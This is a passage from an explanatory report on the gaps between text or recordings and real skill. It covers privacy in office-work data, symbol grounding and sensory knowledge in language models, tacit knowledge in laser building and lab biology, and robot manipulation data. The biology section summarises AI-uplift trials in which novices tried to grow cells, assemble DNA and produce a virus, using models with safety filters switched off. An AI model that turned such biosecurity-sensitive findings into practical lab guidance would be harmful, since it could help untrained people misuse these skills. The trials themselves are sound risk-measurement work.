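The skills helped more than the recordings at every size, and the models' general abilities hardly changed. Sun and colleagues point out that a recording shows a single execution, while a skill explains when a method applies and which rules to follow. If someone at the furniture company recognized the director's dislike of moving costs as a rule, the company could include it in a skill for quarterly reports, and an agent could then use it every quarter. The study used only one collection of recordings and tested whether a model chooses and calls tools correctly, so it doesn't show that skills improve finished office documents.

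### Privacy and ownership

A record of office work usually includes other people's information. The analyst might agree to have her screen recorded, but the recording would also capture the marketing manager's email and the company's ledger. Oderinwale describes a class action alleging that Otter.ai, a service that takes notes in meetings, recorded people who weren't its users and trained on their conversations without consent. Another lawsuit alleged that the design company Figma automatically enrolled its users in AI training.

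Companies usually let users opt out of training. Anthropic has trained on consumer conversations since August 2025 unless the user declines, and the note-taking service Granola has a similar policy. An opt-out does little to protect someone who appears in another person's recording and may not know about it. Granola also promises to anonymize the data, but Oderinwale criticizes the company for giving few details. Anonymity is harder to guarantee in specialized work, because a record without names can still identify someone if only three people do that job.

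Test developers can remove private details by hand. OpenAI told GDPval's contributors not to submit personal or confidential information, and when reviewers found some, the contributors replaced it with realistic made-up details. The RLI's developers did much the same with personal information. This protects people, but Brand and Burnham suspect it also makes the data simpler than real work. For example, a made-up client is unlikely to have the odd billing history that makes a real one difficult.

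Oderinwale is also concerned about who benefits. A company whose software records how experts work can use the recordings to train a model, and its customers may find it hard to leave because another product won't be adapted to their habits. She discusses two alternatives. One is a shared pool of feedback data that many developers could use. The other is a program that observes a person's work across all applications and lets that person decide which applications may use what it has learned. Neither would settle whether the analyst or her employer owns the method she uses to prepare the report.

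## Colour, touch and smell: what text conveys about the senses

An office worker could write down most of the steps that a finished report leaves out, but the smell of burnt sugar or the feel of dough is much harder to put into words. A model that learns only from text never encounters either, though its training data includes millions of sentences by people who have. The dispute over whether such sentences are enough is about grounding, the connection between words and the things, sensations or actions they refer to.

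### The argument that text cannot supply meaning

Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn the language from a Chinese dictionary. She looks up a word, then the words in its definition, and finds only more Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) credits this example to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who used it in 1990 to explain the symbol grounding problem, a term he introduced. A definition only passes on the meaning of the words in it, so if every word got its meaning from other words, there would be no meaning to pass on. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains Harnad's conclusion that some symbols must get their meaning from a relation to the world outside the symbol system.

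Harnad also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarizes. The senses let a person tell things apart and sort them into categories, and these categories give meaning to a basic set of words. Other words can then be defined by combining the basic ones. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition. In 1990 Harnad was criticizing AI that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, but he thinks language models lack grounding too. In *Language writ large*, he suggests that some of their apparent understanding may come from constraints inherent in human language at a very large scale.

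Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a related argument about language models in particular. It has three premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between the expression and something outside language, namely what a speaker wants to communicate with it.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives only the form of language, such as marks on a page.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out the relation.

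It follows that such a model cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. In Bender and Koller's notation, meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent. Understanding *e* means finding the right *i*, but the training text contains only the expressions.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates the limits of learning from text alone with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and, without ever seeing the islands, learns to predict how one of them replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can still get away with "Cool idea, great job!" But when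 a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what a stick or a bear is.

A chatbot today could easily suggest a use for the sticks, because people have written a great deal about bears. Bender and Koller would reply that the amount of text doesn't matter, since people keep wanting to say new things and no collection of past replies can cover them all. Their octopus would also fail the simpler test of picking out a coconut when shown one alongside a rope and a nail.

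Most leading models now train on images as well as text, so the second premise is no longer true of them. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with data such as images. In its strict form, their argument therefore applies only to text-only models, and the main disagreement about those models is over the third premise.

### The traces of perception in text

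People who can see wrote most of the text about colour, and what they saw affected what they wrote. They describe orange as a reddish yellow, confuse navy with black but not with pink, and report that tomatoes turn from green to red. A model that predicts such text well has to learn some of these relations. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, compare the situation to an expedition that reaches a distant planet and finds its inhabitants gone, leaving only a huge archive of text. They ask how much of the inhabitants' perceptual world the visitors could reconstruct from it.

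The two sides are partly talking about different abilities. Someone buying bananas knows that yellow comes between green and brown as the fruit ripens, can pick out the yellow bunch, and has the sensation of seeing yellow. Text can convey the order of the colours. Picking out the bunch also requires some link between the word "yellow" and light, which the octopus lacks. None of the experiments described here tests whether any machine has the sensation.

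A bolder version of the reply is that text models and image models develop more similar representations as they improve, because both learn from data about the same world. A representation is the set of numbers a model computes for a word or a picture, and two models' representations are similar if they place the same things close together. If this is right, one could match words to pictures without any captions by comparing how the two models arrange them. That would challenge another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a model is given English text and unrelated photographs, then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

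Bender and Koller discuss a similar case, programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each. They argue that if these programs became as good as ordinary translation programs, that might mean translation doesn't require understanding. They also regard similarity between words as only a weak reflection of meaning. Even if the maps matched perfectly, a text-only model could not recognize anything, because it has no map of pictures to match.

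### Green bananas and yellow bananas

Text also gives a distorted record of what people perceive. People seldom mention what everyone already knows, a tendency known as reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in a large collection of digitized books. A model that only reproduced these counts would give green a higher probability than yellow as the colour of a banana.

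To measure the effect, Paik and colleagues asked online workers how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colors. They then counted how often each color word came directly before each object's name in the books. On average, a color word preceded the name in 5.6% of cases for objects with one typical color, such as carrots, and in 20.3% for objects that come in any color, such as shirts.

Paik and colleagues next tested text-only models of the time, including GPT-2, by having them complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". The models' color estimates had a correlation of about 0.63 with the counts from books but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's answers. For objects with one typical color, the best model named the right color 42.9% of the time, slightly less often than always choosing the most frequent color in the books (43.9%). They also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images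 with text. They trained small programs on up to 311 objects to estimate colors from the representations of CLIP and two text-only models. When the programs were trained on all 311, CLIP's estimates for new objects had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's answers, compared with about 0.55 for the text-only models.

They concluded that text-only training inherently limits what a model can learn. A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger text-only models on the same objects. The table shows how often each method named the right colour for the 198 objects with one typical colour. Each model was first given five worked examples.

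| Method | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent color in books | – | 43.9% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | about 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest version | about 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest version | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM, largest version | 540 billion | 80.8% |

Researchers examined ten errors made by the largest version of PaLM, a Google model, and only one was a clear mistake (it said that picnic baskets are red). Most of the others involved ambiguous questions. In both model families, the largest version also agreed more with people than with the counts from books.

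Larger models can therefore overcome reporting bias, at least for typical colors. Liu and colleagues did not establish how, but they raise the possibility that longer passages state the typical color in a way that a count of neighboring words would miss. A dictionary or a picture book may well say that a banana is a yellow fruit, and one such sentence is more informative than many mentions of green bananas. Larger models are also better at learning from rare examples, as Huang and colleagues found with their invented tasks.

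Without the worked examples, the largest PaLM did much worse, getting 53.0% right. The model evidently had more knowledge about colors than it used when asked directly, so low scores on such tests are hard to interpret.

### Comparing tones, colors and tastes

Marjieh and colleagues tested whether models capture how sensations relate to one another, which goes beyond single facts such as an object's typical colour. They described pairs of sounds, colours or tastes in text, gave three sample ratings, and asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar each pair was. They averaged ten answers per pair and compared the averages with human data. The human data were mostly similarity ratings, but for loudness and taste they measured how often people mistook one stimulus for another.

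| Quality | What people compared | Highest correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Color | 14 colors | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavors | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Four of the six modalities mentioned in the study's title involve hearing, and none involves touch or smell. Some of the lower scores are better than they look. For consonants, the average ratings from two halves of the participants had a correlation of only 0.46, so GPT-4 could hardly have done better than 0.57.

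When colours are arranged so that those GPT-4 rated as similar lie close together, they form the familiar colour wheel. Arranging tones by GPT-3's similarity ratings produces a spiral that makes one turn per octave, because GPT-3, like Western listeners, rated tones an octave apart as unusually similar.

The models scored highest on pitch, loudness and color, which numbers describe well. They did worse on taste and timbre, which have no simple numerical scale. The prompts identified colors by hex codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue light. A model could estimate how similar two colors are fairly well by comparing these amounts, without drawing on anything people have written about how colors look. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 referred to octaves and frequency ratios for tones and to positions in the mouth for consonants. Textbooks use these terms, so some of the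 knowledge may come from explicit descriptions of perception instead of traces in everyday writing.

The results of a second test are harder to explain by arithmetic. The researchers gave GPT-4 the hex codes of 330 color samples and had it choose from 15 color names, in English and in Russian. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 divided the blues accordingly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its English names scored 0.59 against people's choices, while two groups of people scored 0.73 to 0.75 against each other. GPT-4 chose turquoise especially often, for 46 samples compared with 15 for people.

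Naming the color that a hex code stands for is similar to recognizing a color, except that the code already gives the color as numbers. To name the color of an actual banana, a text-only model would need a camera and a program to turn the picture into numbers.

### Thousands of words, rated for smell and touch

For smell and touch, the main evidence comes from ratings of words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, took about 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. The ratings cover 18 features:

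- Seven are not directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or how exciting a word is.
- Six are sensory: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.
- Five are about movement, and concern the hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth and throat, torso, and the rest of the head.

A typical question was how much one experiences "flower" by smelling. Four models answered the same questions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had been trained on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had been trained on both text and images.

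People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. They tested four models on seven features outside the senses and movement, and in 16 of those 28 comparisons they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4. Among the senses, GPT-4 fell short of human agreement on hearing and smell.

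Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The first explanation would be another case of reporting bias, since people who write about picking up a box hardly ever mention how their torso moved.

These ratings test whether a model can match words to senses. A model can learn from reviews and recipes that "cinnamon" should rate high for smell, but that would not help it identify a jar of cinnamon by its smell. Training on labeled photographs can connect color words to the colors themselves. Developers appear to have almost no comparable data for smell and touch, since OpenAI and Anthropic report no training data other than text, images, audio and video.

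### What training on images changed

Xu and colleagues also looked at where the models trained on images did better than the text-only ones. If images were responsible, the improvement should be largest for features closely tied to sight, such as how easily one can picture something. They used the human ratings to measure how closely each of the 18 features was related to sight. The strength of that relationship explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the correlation between the models' ratings and people's rose from 0.27 with GPT-3.5 to 0.76 with GPT-4 for sight, but only from 0.38 to 0.58 for feet and legs.

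The pattern fits the idea that images helped, but the models also differ in many other ways that the companies have not disclosed. Marjieh and colleagues found evidence against that idea. In their test, GPT-4 improved on the average of the older models by 0.15 for color, 0.16 for both pitch and taste, and 0.14 for consonants. Pictures should help with color far more than with pitch or taste, so they attribute the improvement to richer training on text.

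A more recent study makes the ratings even harder to interpret. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that also accepts images. Its ratings for sight correlated with people's at −0.08, no better than guessing. They trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on an evaluation set of 1,572. For an overall comparison, they calculated how far apart each pair of words was across all the sensory and movement ratings. The correlation between the model's distances and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

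| Further training | English words | Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

The Dutch results, which cover only the senses, show that the model did more than memorize ratings of particular English words. In English, the correlation for touch rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56, and gains for smell were also limited. Wu and colleagues suggest that taste and smell improved less because most words have almost nothing to do with either sense, so the ratings vary too little for the model to learn much from them.

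A few thousand ratings are a tiny amount of text compared with a pretraining corpus. It seems likely that the model had already learned much of what it needed and that the training taught it how to express this on a scale from 0 to 5. Training on similar information in a question-and-answer format barely improved the ratings, which supports this interpretation. If this is right, part of the gap that Xu and colleagues found came from the model's difficulty in using the scale. However, the new ratings came from people with senses, so they also gave the model some new information about perception.

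How researchers ask may matter with newer models too. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments with 21 models, including leading ones. In these experiments, people list whatever properties come to mind for an abstract concept, and they often mention bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' lists consistently differed from people's by a large margin, although earlier studies had found that models can approximate people's ratings of emotion and sensation. The study also found features related to sensation, inner states and social life inside Google's Gemma models. The models thus have some of this information but don't use it as people do when describing a concept freely. Because the concepts were abstract, the result is only indirect evidence of how much current models have learned about the smell or feel of ordinary things.

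### What people born blind know about color

Studies of people born blind can show what language teaches about a missing sense. Xu and colleagues cite several in which people born with little or no sight understood colour concepts and responded to them much as sighted people do. Marjieh and colleagues see a parallel with their own results, since both suggest that language can convey a rich understanding of something the learner has never perceived.

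A person born blind can know that orange is closer to red than to blue, even though she has never seen these colours and can't pick out an orange scarf by sight. Knowing how colours relate and recognising them are separate abilities in people too.

Unlike a text-only model, she can still touch, hear, smell and move, and Xu and colleagues point out that touch and inner sensations are related to visual knowledge. She has held a banana and knows what "ripe" means from its smell and softness, so when someone tells her that ripe bananas are yellow, "yellow" is the only word without a direct link to her senses. This fits Harnad's account, in which people learn many words by combining others already grounded in the senses. A text-only model has no grounded words to start from. The studies of blind people are therefore good evidence that language can fill in for one sense, but weak evidence that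 it can replace all of them.

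## Laboratory work: what written instructions leave out

Written instructions may not be enough even for a person, who can see, touch and smell the things they mention and so has the grounding that a text-only model lacks. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the reason in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." Most cyclists, for example, can't say how they keep a bicycle upright, and someone who memorized an explanation would still fall off. Cyclists rely on tacit knowledge, as a baker does when judging dough by feel. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) credits Polanyi with the idea that scientists have such knowledge too, and lists laser-building, nuclear weapons, biological procedures and veterinary surgery among the areas where it has mattered.

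Laboratory work is a good place to look for tacit knowledge, because scientists publish their methods partly so that others can repeat them. If a published method leaves out something essential, other trained scientists will fail when they try to follow it.

### Copying a laser

Early in 1970, a Canadian defense laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. Such a laser needs an electric discharge that spreads evenly through the gas, but at high pressure the current tends to jump across in a single arc. The laboratory used pulses too short for an arc to form. The TEA laser, as it became known, was fairly small and cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

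By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at all seven, and at five North American laboratories that had helped the technique reach Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or someone had moved between the two. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed, and the builders had to go back or call again.

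The articles left out some things that would have been easy to write down. The early ones served mainly to establish who had been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Competing groups also answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered little, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could miss something important.

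Other details were missing because the people who had built the lasers didn't know which ones mattered. One laser worked because of a property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant. A Canadian scientist noticed this only because of his previous experience. The electrodes, the metal parts that the current passes between, needed less precision than builders thought. The source laboratory supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that better cooperation would have saved about six months and £2,000.

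Later articles were more thorough. One had scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, but an American laboratory trying to follow it still phoned its authors first to check the measurements. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminum.

Collins concedes that someone might have reinvented the laser without help, and a dozen laboratories working on a new device can't show that text is never enough. But a language model trained on the early articles would have had the same incomplete accounts as the physicists. More articles of the same kind would not have supplied the missing point about the transformer.

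### Novices with and without language models

A language model draws on far more accounts than one person could read, and it can answer questions about a particular difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps in a biology laboratory. The researchers were mainly concerned that AI might help untrained people acquire skills that could be misused. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet only and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

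The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks. The first was to measure liquids accurately, and the last was another kind of measurement. The other three made up the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which of the supplied materials they needed. They could try as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

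Participants could not ask anyone for technical help. The organizers blocked email and messaging, and let them read forums but not post. They had no equivalent of the visits and calls that the laser builders relied on.

Four people with models completed the core sequence, as did five without them. Success was much rarer than the researchers had assumed when planning the trial, and rarer than a panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had expected.

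| Completing the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

There were too few successes to conclude much from the difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

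The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five separate tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

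Combining the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices succeed with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with models, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The trial is therefore compatible with no effect and with a large one. The researchers turned to this analysis only after the planned one had proved too weak, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

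The result applies to novices using the models of mid-2025. The organizers supplied the materials and kept the tasks separate, so completing all five would not have shown that a participant could carry out a whole project.

### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge and wrong advice

The benefit may have been small because no text contains what the novices needed. Alternatively, the models may have contained the knowledge, but the novices couldn't extract or apply it.

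Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which favors the first explanation. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn to keep a sample sterile, or to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, more easily from a demonstration than from text. Growing cells depends heavily on these skills, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, far more than the researchers had expected. Videos and repeated attempts were apparently a fair substitute for a teacher in this task.

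Models can give novices useful knowledge for work that involves no physical handling. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. This ratio isn't directly comparable with the 1.42 from the laboratory, because a high starting rate leaves less room for improvement. If 55.3% of novices already succeed at growing cells, even perfect help could raise that rate by a factor of only 1.8.

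Novices also seem to leave much of a model's ability unused. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares scores on difficult questions about virology experiments that went wrong. Experts averaged 22% and novices with models 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Part of the gap between the novices and the latest models may come from differences between the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, though pictures might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at growing cells, possibly because those who were struggling asked for more help.

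The models also often gave wrong advice, which neither explanation takes into account. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA task. Its first step, choosing which of the supplied pieces to join and by what method, can be done entirely at a computer.

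| Group with models, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing correctly because their requests included the right pieces. Many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, so only 29 could have succeeded. Of those 29, 41% did, compared with 21% of all 56. The lower figure had made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

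Many of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill therefore came from wrong choices at the computer. But 17 people chose correctly and still failed, through poor technique or bad advice at a later step. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The principles behind the choice are standard in molecular biology, so the earlier models had probably been trained on enough text about them but failed to apply them to this case.

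Better advice doesn't guarantee that more novices would succeed in the laboratory, and finding out would take another trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes the company's laboratory trials as at an early stage. Its completed trial tested only written plans, and it was so small that one participant earned about 85% of a group's combined score. One of the researchers behind the 2025 trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), proposes running such trials about twice a year. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running.

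### Unclear results and the next experiment

Working scientists also have to interpret unclear results, which they seldom publish. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test with 100 routine tasks based on raw data. OpenAI points out that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, so they may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Because of the same selection, a training corpus made up of papers will have many images that show a finding clearly and few of the blurred or contradictory ones that a novice sees in her first week.

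Deciding what to do after an unclear result is harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks made from laboratories' own records, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. In each task, an agent receives the records up to some decision and must choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which are based on what the laboratory decided, so some choices that didn't meet them may also have been reasonable.

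The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and Reilly and colleagues conclude from tests with one-sentence hints that "the knowledge is there". If so, the agents' difficulty is similar to GPT-5's with its PDF files. GPT-5 could find the formatting errors but rarely looked for them. Papers usually describe the experiments that worked and arrange them in a logical order, so a model trained on papers gets little practice at choosing between experiments when the outcome is unknown.

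### Guiding someone's hands

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices might benefit from augmented reality, which displays guidance over what a person sees as she works. A system with a camera could comment on mistakes as they happen, as a colleague would during a visit. An ordinary video can't do that. The demonstrator's tools and surroundings also often look different from the viewer's, a mismatch that *Substantial, Decomposable, and Invisible* (2026) calls substantial.

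Researchers have begun testing live guidance on other manual work, but with few participants. *WeldAR* (2026) compares it with instructional video for teaching welding, using data from 24 beginners. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025), 12 people did tasks such as making tea or a quesadilla. Each person did the same task three times, once unaided, once with paper instructions and once with an AI agent. The researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favor one kind of help. But someone who starts with the agent may remember its advice when later working unaided, which would make the agent look less useful than it was.

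*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, recommends testing whether people remember a skill, can use it in a new case and can manage without the glasses. Hong and colleagues measured only whether people finished a task with help available. That is a sensible measure of the risk of misuse, but a person can finish a task by following prompts and learn little of the skill.

The survey also recommends that recordings of experts include common mistakes and the reasons for each step. Experts often can't state those reasons, and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) explores whether a model can state them instead. In one experiment, novice tutors received different written accounts of experts' tacit knowledge and then replied to students' mistakes. Tutoring by text is a favorable case because the conversation preserves nearly everything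 the tutor did, but a transcript of a visit to a laser laboratory would have left out the transformer unless someone mentioned it.

A camera would have recorded the transformer but not its electrical properties. Video also captures little of how hard a person presses or grips. Human learners can often fill in what is missing because they have been holding, pouring and stirring things since childhood. Instructions for them can therefore leave out most of the movements, but a robot has to learn those as well.

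## Robot manipulation: a skill with almost no record online

Instructions for folding a T-shirt fit into a few lines: lay the shirt face down, fold each side toward the middle, then fold the bottom up to the collar. To follow them, a robot must work out many times a second how to move each of its joints while the cloth bends and slides. Roboticists call this manipulation, and the web has almost no record of it that a robot could copy directly.

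Even picking up the hem is difficult. A person presses lightly, slides her fingertips until the fabric wrinkles, and closes them on one layer without catching the layer below. If the cloth starts to slip, she feels it and tightens her grip within a fraction of a second, usually without noticing that she has.

| What the person does | What text usually keeps | What ordinary video keeps |
|---|---|---|
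| Presses her fingertips against the cloth | "Pinch the hem" | Where the fingers are, unless the cloth hides them, but not how hard they press |
| Feels the cloth slip and grips harder | Nothing | A tiny movement at most |
| Moves shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingers together | "Fold the sleeve in" | A flat picture, from which a viewer can only estimate the angles of the joints |
| Straightens a fold that is going crooked | "Smooth out any wrinkles" | The correction, but not the pull in the fabric that prompted it |

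Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes one from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Its training is similar to predicting the next token. In principle, the penalty at each moment of a recording is

−log π(*a* | *o*, *l*)

where *o* stands for the camera images, *l* for the instruction, *a* for the movement that came next, and π for the probability the model gave to that movement. In practice, the model starts with random numbers and refines them into a movement in five steps. The web is full of *o* and *l*, in the form of pictures of shirts and sentences about folding them, but it hardly ever supplies the matching *a*.

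### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of this shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. He takes the number from a social media post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence and doesn't print the steps, but ordinary assumptions give nearly the same result:

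1. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at three quarters of a word per token, has about 11 trillion words.
2. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes about 47 billion minutes, or 780 million hours.
3. A year has 8,760 hours, so the reader needs about 89,000 years without a break.

The estimated reading time would double if the corpus were twice as large, and triple if the reader read eight hours a day instead of around the clock. Goldberg's description of the corpus also varies. He counts text and images in his editorial, but only text in an interview, The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

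Goldberg estimated that the largest set of recordings from remote-controlled robots contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he wrote, robots would take 100,000 years to have as much data as ChatGPT.

The rate of data collection has changed a great deal since. According to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), the American start-up Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of data, or about 57 years. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years, or 876 million hours, is still about 1,750 times as large. The company's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) reported that it was collecting more than 10,000 new hours a week. At that pace, it would need about 1,700 years to reach 876 million hours, far less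 than 100,000 years.

However, an hour of reading isn't directly comparable to an hour of movement. The imaginary reader gets through about 19,000 tokens an hour. A robot recording with 25 measurements a second has 90,000 moments in an hour, each with camera images and joint positions. If GEN-1's data had 25 moments a second, it would contain 45 billion of them, and the 15-trillion-token corpus would be about 330 times as large, compared with 1,750 times when measured in hours. With 100 moments a second, the ratio would be 83.

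Counting moments is not obviously better, because a hand barely moves in a twenty-fifth of a second, so neighboring moments are nearly identical. Text is much more condensed. A person can read "she folded the laundry and packed for the trip" in about two seconds, though the work may have taken an hour. Variety also matters, since the hundredth recording of folding the same towel adds less than the first recording of folding a fitted sheet. Nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot needs. Goldberg expects it to need more than a language model, but a robot that only does housework wouldn't have to learn most of what a web corpus covers. The 100,000-year figure is therefore good evidence of a large shortage, but a poor basis for predicting how long it will last.

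### Remote control and handheld grippers

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records its camera images and joint movements. In one common setup, the operator moves a copy of the robot's arm and the robot's arm follows. The recording then contains exactly the movements the robot has to learn. But as Goldberg points out, eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data. Every operator also needs a robot.

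Cheaper hardware has helped. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post about data-driven robotics, says a single research arm used to cost $30,000, and slightly more than that now buys a mobile kit with four arms, based on a design called ALOHA. Labor remains expensive, and the recordings tend to cover few tasks. For an earlier model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 400 hours of teleoperation for folding towels and 338 for taking Lego apart. Generalist AI says operators move slowly and less fluidly because they can't feel what the robot touches, can't see the scene well, and have to work with a delay in the robot's response. The company has an interest in this comparison because it built its own models on a different method.

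That method doesn't use a robot. People wear sensors or hold a gripper like a robot's while they do ordinary work, and the device records images and movements. They can work at normal speed in homes, factories and shops, and they can feel the object through the tool. Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings with handheld grippers. To label them, it cut the recordings into pieces of equal length and had another model describe how the gripper and the objects had changed in each piece. The labeling took about two weeks.

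The weakness is that a person's arm differs from a robot's, so Xiaomi needed about 10,000 more hours of data to adapt its model, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots. A device also misses whatever it has no sensor for, so the person may feel the cloth slip without the data recording it.

Researchers can record touch if they add sensors. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a test kitchen at the university where volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids while instruments record their fingertip pressure, joint forces and gaze direction. This comes much closer to a full physical record of the work, but both the room and the volunteers need special equipment. Purpose-built facilities are also common in commercial data collection. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000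 hours of robotics data in one year.

### Video and working robots

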